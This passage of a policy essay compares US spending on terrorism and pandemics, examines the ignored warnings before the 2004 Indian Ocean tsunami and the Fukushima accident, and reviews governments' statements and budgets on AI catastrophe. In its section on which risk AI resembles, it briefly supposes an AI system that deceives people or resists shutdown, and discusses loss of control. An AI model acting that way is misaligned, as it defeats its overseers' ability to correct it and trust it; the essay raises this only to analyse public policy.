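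A biological attack belongs on both sides of the comparison, because terrorists who released a contagious pathogen would cause a pandemic. Hospitals would need the same tests, vaccines and spare beds as in a natural one. Fan and colleagues counted only influenza, so including engineered diseases would raise their estimate of expected deaths from pandemics.

### The defence of high counterterrorism spending

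The break-even calculation already allows for the possibility that few Americans died because the spending worked. To justify the spending, its defenders would therefore have to show that security measures stopped or deterred a very large number of attacks.

Mueller and Stewart doubted that agencies had foiled attacks the public didn't know about. Agencies usually publicise the plots they foil. When the *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials to describe undisclosed successes, even in general terms, they gave her none. The FBI has estimated that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, so some would-be attackers may have gone to prison for lesser crimes. But none of those released after short sentences appears among the 54 known cases.

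Deterrence is harder to rule out. Guards may discourage an attack on an army base, but a determined attacker can choose a shopping centre instead. The best evidence against a large deterrent effect is that there were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new security measures were in place. However, that period was short, and the public was unusually alert.

Another defence of high spending on terrorism is that it prevents panic. This can justify high spending on pandemics too, so it does little to explain a gap between the two. Of the $200 billion lost through September 11, deaths accounted for about $20 billion and lost output for at least $70 billion. Fear therefore caused much of the damage, and a government could reasonably pay to avoid it. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people but cost more than $40 billion, mainly because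 people stayed away from shops and aircraft. That is at least $50 million per death, compared with about $67 million for September 11.

Fear and security measures can also cause deaths. According to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, fear of flying and the nuisance of extra screening had caused 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003. The estimate combines both causes, so the screening policy accounts for only part of the total.

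### Why the two risks got such different treatment

Discounting can't explain the gap in spending. Either disaster could happen in any year, so a given discount rate reduces both losses by about the same proportion. The British discount rate review recommended the same low rate for pandemic preparedness and for measures against the largest terrorist attacks.

Election timing doesn't explain it either. If influenza pandemics come about every 30 years, a president has roughly a one-in-eight chance of facing one in a four-year term. Even a leader who ignored everything beyond the next election would have had good reason to prepare.

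Mueller and Stewart put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million, according to the Independent Institute. The chance of dying in an influenza pandemic, averaged over the years, is about one in 43,000. If people rounded probabilities below some threshold to zero, they would have ignored terrorism before pandemics, but they haven't. The public's reaction to terrorism fits Sunstein's probability neglect much better.

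Sunstein made a related comparison in a 2007 essay on Americans' different reactions to terrorism and climate change. By then, the Iraq war had cost the United States more than the expected cost of joining the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He argued that Americans were doing a rough cost-benefit analysis. They expected action against terrorism to protect them soon at a tolerable cost, and action on climate change to do little for them in the near future. Memories of September 11, outrage at the attackers and neglect of probability all increased the benefit they expected from fighting terrorism. He thought Americans would support costly climate policy only if the cost fell or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic incident, persuaded them that they had much to gain soon.

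Pandemics are a cleaner comparison with terrorism than climate change is, because they can kill Americans within months, while the worst harm from climate change is far off and much of it will fall on foreigners. The gap between spending on terrorism and spending on pandemics was still enormous, so distance in time and space can't fully explain it.

The remaining possible explanations are vividness, an enemy to blame, industry interests and the existence of agencies whose job is security. The first two are hard to separate because September 11 involved both, but spending on disease helps somewhat. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, and $1.1 billion of it went to preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. Bird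 flu then killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, and states eventually received $550 million to prepare for a pandemic (*Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). A frightening natural threat can therefore increase spending even when there is no enemy to blame.

By 2017, the government was spending about 13% of its health security budget on bioterrorism and 10% on pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. Natural disease has killed far more people, so this split favors the threat from human enemies, but by nothing like a hundredfold. Most of the gap between terrorism and pandemic spending comes from policing, intelligence and airport security, which are outside the health budget.

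Security agencies probably explain much of the difference in spending. Counterterrorism has a large department that must justify its budget every year. Top officials also see the "Threat Matrix", a spreadsheet of thousands of leads, every day, so terrorism never drops off the president's agenda as less urgent problems do. Health security, by contrast, was spread across nearly 200 programmes in twelve departments, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018).

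Vivid fear helped create the Department of Homeland Security, so the department's existence is a better explanation for why the spending continued than for why it began. The department's high budget also wasn't the result of calculation. In 2010 a National Research Council committee praised its analysis of natural hazards as nearly state of the art, but couldn't find any adequate method behind its decisions on terrorism.

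Industry interests seem a weaker explanation for the gap. Drug companies profit from pandemic preparedness, just as security contractors profit from fear of terrorism. Governments can also overrule a powerful industry after a crisis. After the 2008 financial crash, regulators made the world's largest banks hold more capital to absorb losses. The National Academy of Medicine commission put the direct cost of one such rule at $17 billion, nearly four times the spending it recommended for pandemics.

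None of these causes makes high spending on terrorism inevitable. Britain, Canada and Australia each spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, even though Britain may face a greater internal threat (Conversable Economist, *Putting terrorism risks in context*, 2014). Mueller and Stewart found that voters have often accepted a restrained response. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they argued that ordinary people may understandably let emotion overwhelm analysis, but officials in charge of public safety shouldn't.

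### Preparedness funding after Covid-19

Counterterrorism budgets rose after 2001 and stayed up, but pandemic preparedness budgets had no such lasting increase after 2020. A pandemic that killed more than a million Americans is the kind of dramatic incident that should make people demand protection, so experience was not enough to correct the neglect.

Emergency money arrived, but much of it was temporary. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was ending more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants, which were also paying for laboratories and disease surveillance. In August it cancelled nearly $500 million in contracts for research on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind several Covid-19 vaccines. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026 (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026, *Ready or Not*). Abramsky (2026), in *Experts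 Sound the Alarm*, puts the loss to states and local communities since January 2025 at $11.4 billion. That equals the amount the government first said it would take back from grants run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. Courts blocked the cuts for states that sued, so the actual loss may be smaller.

The administration also asked Congress to halve the CDC's budget for 2026. The request would have cut the main grant for state and local preparedness by 52% (ASPPH's *Friday Letter*) and ended a hospital preparedness fund created after September 11 (Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful*, 2025). Congress refused most of this. The law that President Trump signed in February 2026 kept the CDC's budget at about $9.2 billion, with $735 million for the state and local grants and $307 million for the hospital fund.

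Although its funding stayed level, the CDC lost about 28% of its workforce between late 2024 and May 2026 (Trust for America's Health, 2026, *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*). In July the agencies responsible for medical emergencies said they needed $53.3 billion over the next three years, but they would get only $20 billion if budgets stayed flat (CIDRAP, *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The White House again asked for deep cuts for 2027, and by October Congress looked certain to reject them again (Faust, 2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*).

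The pattern was similar before the pandemic. The first Trump administration proposed cutting health security by 9% for 2018, though Congress rejected many of the cuts. State preparedness grants had fallen by 40% from their 2006 peak (*Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*), and the hospital programme shrank steadily from 2003 to 2018 (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*). Covid-19 doesn't seem to have changed this pattern, although 2025 and 2026 are unusually unfavourable years to judge by because the second Trump administration is hostile to public health agencies.

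How governments respond to quiet years may matter as much as how they respond to disasters. Participants in the *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* observed that when preparedness works, officials may cut it because the threat seems to have been dealt with. Officials did not draw that conclusion about terrorism after 2001, despite a decade with few deaths. People can take a quiet period as proof that protection is working or that it is unnecessary, and they are more likely to think it is working when an enemy might still be plotting.

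### Which risk AI catastrophe resembles

An AI catastrophe could resemble either terrorism or a pandemic, depending on how it happens. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen, there would be culprits to pursue, and police and intelligence agencies would already be looking for such groups. Judging by the American record, governments would probably fund that search readily, but would be less reliable at funding the vaccines and hospital beds that would save lives if it failed.

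Loss of control over AI is more like a pandemic than a terrorist attack. It could happen without anyone intending harm, and it would grow out of an activity people value, much as disease spreads through air travel. No long-established agency has preventing it as a main task. Unlike public health agencies, people seeking money to prevent it have no past disasters to cite.

The public might come to see loss of control of AI as more like terrorism than a pandemic is. An AI system that deceived people or resisted shutdown might look like an enemy in a way that influenza can't, and the company that built it would be easy to blame. Some advocates hope to encourage this view by presenting loss of control as a security threat. But counterterrorism mostly meant hiring people and buying equipment, which created contractors and officials with reasons to defend the budget. Preventing loss of control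 would also mean restricting some of the country's most valuable companies, which have reason to resist.

A government may therefore treat AI misuse and loss of control very differently, even if its advisers consider them equally likely and equally deadly. Its spending on misuse would then be a poor guide to how seriously it takes loss of control. Funding could also depend on which kind of incident comes first. A deliberate attack using AI would probably bring lasting new funding, while an accident might bring only emergency grants that soon run out, as happened after Covid-19.

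## The warnings before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and Fukushima

Before a first incident, officials have only warnings to go on. In 1998, experts warned that a large tsunami could hit Thailand, and in the decade before 2011, experts warned of one at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. In both cases, the people who could have prepared did very little. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) reports that the tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed over 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 killed over 15,000 people in Japan and set off the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl.

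### Evidence about Sumatra before 2004

An earthquake of about magnitude 9.2 caused the 2004 tsunami. It broke some 1,500 km of the fault running north from Sumatra past the Nicobar and Andaman Islands. Geologists knew that the fault could produce enormous earthquakes further south. In 1999 they had estimated from coral growth patterns that an earthquake there in 1833 reached about magnitude 9. But the part that broke in 2004 had no recorded earthquake above magnitude 7.9 in the previous two centuries. An official who knew the research could have expected a tsunami in western Sumatra, but had little reason to expect one that would devastate Thailand.

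Better evidence of the danger was buried in marshes on the Thai coast north of Phuket, where Kruawun Jankaew and colleagues found older sheets of sand beneath the one from 2004. Earlier tsunamis had probably left them, the latest about 550–700 years ago. The team published this in 2008, so it wasn't a warning that anyone ignored before the disaster. But it suggests that a modest amount of digging could have revealed the danger if a government had commissioned it.

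Before the 2004 tsunami, no organisation was responsible for warning countries around the Indian Ocean of tsunamis. Countries around the Pacific had shared a warning system since the 1960s, with a centre in Hawaii. In 2003 the seismologist Phil Cummins urged the international group that coordinated the Pacific system to cover the Indian Ocean as well. The group set up a working party, but the Indian Ocean still had no system when the tsunami came.

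### Smith Dharmasaroja's warning

In 1998 a tsunami killed more than 1,000 people in Papua New Guinea. Smith Dharmasaroja, a Thai government meteorologist, then called for a warning system in Thailand. According to VOA's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System*, critics accused him of scaring away tourists and harming business, and he eventually had to retire. Thailand was in a financial crisis and badly needed the foreign currency that tourists brought.

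Smith had told the public that a tsunami was "going to occur for sure", as Barta (2005) reported in *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role*. Villagers on the west coast thought it was imminent and ran into the hills, causing traffic accidents. The Himalayan Times' *Once ostracised for tsunami warnings, Thai weatherman is now lionised* reports that the panic and rumours lasted about a week and that Smith had given a similar warning in 1993.

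He was right about the coast, but his warning was weak evidence. Papua New Guinea is thousands of kilometres from Sumatra, so officials could infer little about the risk in Thailand from a tsunami there. He gave no date, and the wave came six years after the villagers fled. Officials could sensibly have rejected his certainty and still looked into his proposal, because a warning system is worth having even if a tsunami is only possible. The complaints reporters recorded were mostly about panic and tourism, and barely addressed whether he was right.

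### The hour before the waves

Thailand's Meteorological Department detected the earthquake on the morning of 26 December 2004, and later said it had known about an hour before the waves arrived that a tsunami was possible. But it couldn't tell how large the waves would be, and it was reluctant to issue a warning that might harm tourism and anger the government, according to Fox News' *Thai Predicted Tsunami, No One Listened*. One official said in Democracy Now!'s *Thailand Held Off Warning to Protect Tourism Industry* (2004) that if the department had issued a warning and no wave had followed, "it would have been the death of tourism in those areas". Nearly 5,400 people died in Thailand, according to CBS News.

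A warning would have been worth the risk of a false alarm even if a deadly tsunami seemed quite unlikely. Suppose a warning would have saved half of those people, the government valued each life at $1 million, and a false alarm would have cost the tourist industry $100 million. The government should then have warned people if it thought the chance of a deadly tsunami was above about 3.6%.

The forecasters had different incentives. People would blame them if they gave a warning and nothing happened, as they had blamed Smith, but if they stayed silent and the waves came, they had a good excuse. Thailand's disaster agency still gives that excuse in The ASEAN Magazine's *Thailand’s Progress 20 Years After the Indian Ocean Tsunami*, saying the country then had no tsunami warning system, too little expertise, and no emergency plan in the six provinces on that coast.

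Most of the victims lived in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the first waves arrived within about half an hour of the earthquake, so better forecasting in Thailand or Hawaii would have done little for them. People there needed to know that a strong earthquake is a reason to run uphill. On the nearby island of Simeulue, families had passed down that advice since a tsunami in 1907, and only about seven of the island's 78,000 people died in 2004.

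The Thai case mainly shows the effect of an immediate cost and of having nobody in charge of the danger. It is weaker evidence about the effect of elections. The government of 1998 had left office before the tsunami, so a leader who cared only about the next vote lost nothing by ignoring Smith. But hotel owners objected too, and they had no election to win. People probably also treated the small risk as zero, since no Thai had ever seen a tsunami like it.

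### What Fukushima's owner knew

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached on the local coast in 1960. The site was originally a bluff about 30 metres high, but TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater to the reactors.

Chroniclers had recorded a much larger wave in 869, when the Jogan tsunami flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that a 1974 catalogue gave it one of the highest intensity ratings in Japan and cited 19 earlier studies. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that in the years before the accident, researchers also found layers of sediment from such floods and concluded that massive tsunamis had struck the region about once every thousand years.

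In July 2002 a government research body estimated a 20% chance of a tsunami-causing earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault that runs offshore past Fukushima (summarised in Nuclear Engineering International). That year the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami at the plant. TEPCO refused, according to a regulator's written testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018). It did raise its design tsunami height to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers.

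TEPCO's own staff gave the sharpest warning. A group working on earthquake safety agreed to use the 2002 assessment and asked a subsidiary to calculate the largest wave it implied. In March 2008 the subsidiary reported that water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level. Acton and Hibbs link this estimate to a repeat of the 869 earthquake, but the court evidence links it to the 2002 assessment. One employee was so sure the company would act that he told colleagues by email to expect "major renovations", according to The Mainichi's *TEPCO staffer testifies execs put off tsunami measures at Fukushima plant* (2018).

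In June the group took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, and on his instructions it began studying how to get a permit for a seawall. In July he told the group that TEPCO wouldn't adopt the estimate, according to *TEPCO worker*, a news report on an employee's testimony. He wanted the Society of Civil Engineers to examine it first. At his trial Muto called this "an appropriate procedure" because he thought the data behind the estimate had little credibility, and he denied trying to buy time (The Japan Times, 2018). TEPCO describes the figures as trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions, because scientists hadn't yet settled on a model of how an earthquake off Fukushima would produce a tsunami.

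Testimony from another colleague, Kazuhiko Yamashita, seems to conflict with that defence. He said that TEPCO's top executives had accepted a tsunami forecast of 7.7 metres in February 2008 and ordered a 10-metre seawall (The Diplomat's *Ex-TEPCO Executive Downplays Role in Fukushima Nuclear Meltdown* (2018)). If he was right, they were willing to build the wall until the estimated tsunami height doubled.

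Experts also warned the regulator, NISA. The seismologist Kenji Satake explained his research on the Jogan tsunami to the agency in early 2009, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. That June another expert, Yukinobu Okamura, demanded to know why a safety review of the plant had ignored the Jogan tsunami, and called the omission unacceptable. NISA approved the review the next month. The timeline shows that TEPCO took some countermeasures in August and September, but based them on the civil engineers' existing method, which by then gave a wave height of 6.1 metres. TEPCO looked for ancient tsunami deposits near the plant and treated what it found as unimportant. One seismologist later noted that the site had no record of great damage because a high cliff had stood there until TEPCO removed it.

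TEPCO gave NISA its 2008 estimates on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 13 metres struck the plant, and the water reached heights of 14 or 15 metres in many places. It destroyed the seawater pumps and disabled nearly all the emergency generators, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

### What protection would have cost

Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate that TEPCO could have raised the emergency generators by six metres for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Waterproofing would have cost more. After a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, France improved flood protection at all 19 of its nuclear power stations for €110 million, or about €6 million each. The island of Okushiri offers a rough guide to the price of a large wall. Japan spent over $600 million there on an 11-metre seawall and other works after a tsunami in 1993.

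In 2022 a court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at ¥13.3 trillion, about $97 billion. The table shows each measure's cost divided by that sum, which is the chance of a disaster over 30 years at which the measure would just pay for itself, assuming it would have prevented the whole loss.

| Measure | Approximate cost | Break-even chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the generators | $1 million | 1 in 97,000 |
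| Flood-proofing, at the average French cost | $8 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| Seawall, at the cost of the Okushiri works | $600 million | 1 in 160 |

Raising the generators might not have been enough. Acton and Hibbs note that the tsunami also destroyed the pumps that cooled most of them and swamped the panels that distributed their power. But even if raising them had only a one in ten chance of preventing the accident, a risk of one in 9,700 would have justified it. At the official 20% figure, even the seawall would have paid for itself if one in 32 of the predicted earthquakes would have flooded the plant. Discounting at 7% raises all these thresholds by a factor of about 2.4, but the cheaper measures still look well worth their cost.

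So neither construction costs nor discounting can explain why TEPCO didn't take even the cheaper measures. It feared the cost of admitting the danger. The main inquiry, by the National Diet of Japan, interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that TEPCO judged tsunami risk by whether the issue might force it to shut reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits. A long shutdown could have cost it billions of dollars, and its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had already closed after an earthquake in 2007.

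Japanese nuclear operators, unlike nearly all others, face unlimited liability for accidents, which should have given TEPCO a reason to act on the warnings. However, a company can't pay out more than it has, and the commission found that TEPCO's management relied on the government to take final responsibility.

### A regulator close to the industry

NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Senior regulators retired to well-paid jobs at the utilities, and industry experts worked at the agency that gave NISA technical support. Economists call the likely result regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

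The Diet's commission found that NISA had told the power companies they needn't prepare for a complete loss of power because the probability was small, and had then asked them to write a report justifying this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of the arrangement. It also found that NISA had adopted the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunamis without checking it, although power companies had improperly influenced the method, and that NISA had let TEPCO move the deadline for its earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016.

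According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA kept no records of its instructions on tsunami defences and published nothing about them, so residents and outside experts had no way to object.

Acton and Hibbs put more weight on disbelief, concluding that neither TEPCO nor NISA pressed the issue because neither thought an extreme tsunami was a serious threat. This is compatible with regulatory capture, since people find it easier to dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would be expensive. Acton and Hibbs also found that Japanese officials and executives still disagreed after the accident about whether NISA had had the authority to impose tsunami standards, so each side could say that protection was the other's responsibility.

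Election cycles explain little here, because TEPCO was a private company whose executives answered to shareholders, and career officials ran NISA. Executives leave after a few years, so they may have neglected long-term risks, but the evidence points more directly to the consequences of admitting a problem, uncertainty about the estimate and the lack of a regulator willing to insist on action.

### Plants that were better prepared

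The commission's chairman called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done no better. The history of the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake, is strong evidence against his view.

Tohoku Electric planned the site of its Onagawa nuclear plant in 1968. Interviews with local people and the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 suggested a maximum height of about 3 metres. But the planning committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and although it didn't know how high those had been at Onagawa, it set the ground level at 14.8 metres. According to the company and Japanese safety officials, an engineer with personal knowledge of the local danger had insisted on higher ground. In 2011 the earthquake lowered the site by a metre and a wave of about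 13 metres arrived. The main tsunami stopped short of the reactor buildings, and all three reactors shut down safely.

Tohoku Electric made its choice before it built anything, whereas TEPCO would have had to alter a working plant and admit that its licence was based on a mistake. The Tokai Dai-ni plant, south of Fukushima, is a closer comparison because its owner improved an existing site. The owner began building a wall around the plant's seawater pumps after the local prefecture produced a new tsunami estimate, and finished it two days before the tsunami. Workers had waterproofed one of the two pump pits but not the other, which flooded. The plant lost one of its three emergency generators. Acton and Hibbs think it would almost certainly have lost all three without the work.

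Preparation sometimes failed. Okushiri built a 4.5-metre seawall after a tsunami in 1983, and ten years later an 11-metre flood went over it. Kamaishi's breakwater, which took three decades and nearly $1.5 billion to build, largely collapsed in the 2011 tsunami. Still, the Onagawa and Tokai Dai-ni nuclear plants show that Japanese companies could act on the same kind of uncertain evidence that TEPCO had.

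The difference may lie in the companies. A 2014 report by the American National Research Council, quoted in International House of Japan (2026), named the lack of a strong safety culture as an important factor in the accident. But safety culture is a vague explanation, and after an accident it's easy to say that any company had a bad safety culture. Acton and Hibbs offer a more specific explanation, that local staff took part in decisions at Onagawa, while TEPCO made its decisions in Tokyo.

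### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the wave. In 2017 the Fukushima District Court ruled that the government and TEPCO should have foreseen a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres based on the 2002 assessment (The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017)). In June 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the government in four similar cases. It accepted the tsunami calculation as reasonable, according to JAIF, an industry body. But it found that the real tsunami was so much larger that measures based on the calculation wouldn't have stopped it (The Nation's *Japan’s government not liable for damages to refugees over Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022)).

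That reasoning depends on what the government would have ordered. In the calculation, the waves came from the south, so TEPCO would have built its seawall there, but the 2011 waves came from a different direction. The Supreme Court of Japan reasoned that Japanese plants at the time relied on structures such as seawalls to keep water off the site. Yet the owner of Tokai Dai-ni was already making pump rooms watertight there, and raised generators would have helped whichever way the waves came. *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, complains that the court avoided a clear judgment on foreseeability.

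A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO the ¥13.3 trillion. It found both the assessment and the 15.7-metre estimate credible, and held that nuclear operators must prevent accidents even when the possibility is remote (The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022)). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. The presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it wasn't enough to justify starting construction quickly and that the wave was "not foreseeable" (Nuclear Engineering International).

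In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of the executives of criminal charges because it doubted the assessment's reliability, and a higher court agreed in 2023. In March 2025, after one of the three had died, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and the other executive final, saying that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable (Newsday).

Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones, which explains some of the disagreement. But the courts also had to decide whether the wave was foreseeable or not, when the evidence gave only a probability. A 20% chance in 30 years may be too low to hold an executive liable for a disaster, yet far more than enough to justify moving a generator. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how far directors should be liable for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. If the 2025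 rulings are a guide, the threat of a lawsuit will do little to make directors prepare.

### How many such warnings prove false

After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find someone who predicted it. They seldom look for people who predicted disasters that never happened, so a history of ignored warnings makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

There are only partial counts of similar warnings. American government scientists have estimated that about three quarters of the tsunami warnings for Hawaii after 1948 were false alarms. In 1976 the Japanese seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo, at any time. Japan passed a special law to prepare for it, but the great earthquake of 2011 struck off the northeast coast instead. The official assessment itself implied an 80% chance that no such earthquake would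 come within 30 years.

Muto's decision also looks worse in hindsight. If the 20% risk was spread evenly over the 30 years, the chance of such an earthquake in the 32 months between his decision and the accident was only about 2%. Waiting that long would usually have done no harm, and few people outside TEPCO would have heard of the estimate.

High rates of false alarms don't excuse either failure, because the right response depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. In Hawaii, one warning in four proved true, well above the 3.6% chance that would have justified a warning in Thailand. Similarly, if ten nuclear plants each faced a 20% risk and each spent $1 million on raising generators, eight would probably have wasted the money, but the total cost would be trivial compared with that of one meltdown.

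Acton and Hibbs acknowledge that warning signs are easier to spot afterwards, and say only that better methods "might" have revealed the danger. They think the clearest signs were procedural failures. TEPCO hadn't fully applied even the Japanese method for assessing tsunamis, that method lagged behind international standards, and NISA hadn't reviewed the results. An inspector could have found these failures in 2010 without knowing whether a tsunami was coming.

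### Public and disputed warnings about AI

TEPCO kept its estimate private, while warnings of AI catastrophe have been in the news for years, so governments can't claim not to know about them. But Smith's warning was also public, and publicity doesn't show whether a warning is right. Disagreement among experts gives governments a reason to wait, much as the lack of an earthquake model gave TEPCO one.

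The evidence about AI is also harder to improve. Geologists could dig for traces of the tsunami of 869, but there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes. Much of the best evidence comes from tests on the newest systems, which are controlled by the companies that build them. A government that relies on those companies for expertise risks repeating NISA's mistake, even if every company is honest.

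The argument for cheap precautions applies to AI better than the argument for expensive ones. Stopping AI development because of a false warning would delay medical and economic benefits worth far more than the price of a few generators. An inspection programme costs much less, so it can be worthwhile even if most warnings are wrong. But while engineers know that water won't reach a generator on high ground, governments can't be as confident that inspections, or any other measure to control advanced AI, will work.

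The people who most need to learn from small incidents may not do so. Japanese nuclear experts knew about the flood at Blayais, and the 2004 tsunami had flooded the pumps at an Indian nuclear plant, which shut down safely. Neither event led TEPCO to protect its pumps against a wave much higher than its official estimate. After an accident at one AI company, its rivals could likewise believe that their own systems are different. Even in Thailand, which lost thousands of people in the tsunami, tourist facilities along the coast hadn't connected to the new national warning centre a year later, according to CBS News.

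TEPCO's referral to the civil engineers also complicates the idea that officials who merely doubt a danger will fund research into it. TEPCO asked for a study, but 32 months after Muto's decision it still hadn't acted on the 15.7-metre estimate, and its precautions in the meantime assumed a wave less than half as high. When a government responds to warnings about AI by asking for more research, the best signs that it wants an answer rather than a delay are that it sets a deadline and provides some protection against the worse estimates while it waits.

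## What governments have said, spent and legislated on AI catastrophe

Governments have treated warnings about AI much as TEPCO treated its tsunami estimate, by asking experts to study them. Many have also said publicly that the danger is real, but their budgets and laws since then are a better guide to how much weight they give it.

### Official statements of the danger

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government. They agreed that the most capable AI models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that the causes could include misuse and problems in controlling AI. They promised to study the risks together and build policies in response, while recognising the value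 of a "pro-innovation" approach. The declaration doesn't mention extinction or commit anyone to a budget or a limit on AI development. It also gives no probability or other figure that an official could put into the decision rule.

Britain's National Risk Register scores sudden emergencies, such as pandemics, by likelihood and impact. It doesn't score "chronic" risks, and the 2023 edition listed AI among them. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people needn't lose sleep over it.

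Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but its authors had full control of the contents, so it isn't an official statement of governments' views. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a minister can welcome it without promising anything. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write risk management into law.

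Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in Australia, made the frankest statement by a serving minister in his May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published. He called advanced AI probably the most dangerous technology humanity has created, and cited Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers as evidence. He said governments don't act on such figures because prevention may have a high social return but "a low political return", and because individual voters gain almost nothing by learning about the subject. But Leigh wasn't the minister in charge of AI policy and said he wasn't advocating any single policy, so the lecture doesn't show what his government had decided.

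### Safety budgets and promotion budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, has one of the largest budgets of any such government body. The British science department, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation will reduce what the money buys, and AI will probably change a great deal over the same period.

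The £240 million for those four years is 12% of the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Up to £500 million of the £2 billion will go to a Sovereign AI Unit that works with companies. UKRI, the main public research funder, has separately committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the government's announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

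The American counterpart is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and by November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

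| Programme | Amount | Multiple of that country's yearly safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (DSIT) | £60 million a year | 1 |
| UKRI's AI funding | £400 million a year on average | 7 |
| US centre (ABC News) | $10 million a year | 1 |
| US pledge for AI in publicly backed science (Kovac) | $5 billion in total | 500 |
| Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 1,340 |

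The U.S. pledged the $5 billion in July 2026, although the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Pentagon's figure covers drones and other machines as well as the AI that runs them. Neighbouring budgets in the table are not perfectly comparable, and testing a model costs much less than building a supercomputer or a fleet of drones, so a low ratio of safety spending to promotion spending doesn't prove neglect.

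A better check is to ask what another $10 million would have to achieve. If the United States values a life at $10 million, doubling the centre's budget for a year would pay for itself by saving one expected American life, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 340 million. After the earlier example's markdowns, a half for discounting and a tenth for political weight, the necessary reduction is still only one in 17 million. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was just one in a thousand would have to believe that the money removed less than a seventeen-thousandth of it. (An agency without a permanent director might manage even less than that, but the government could appoint one.)

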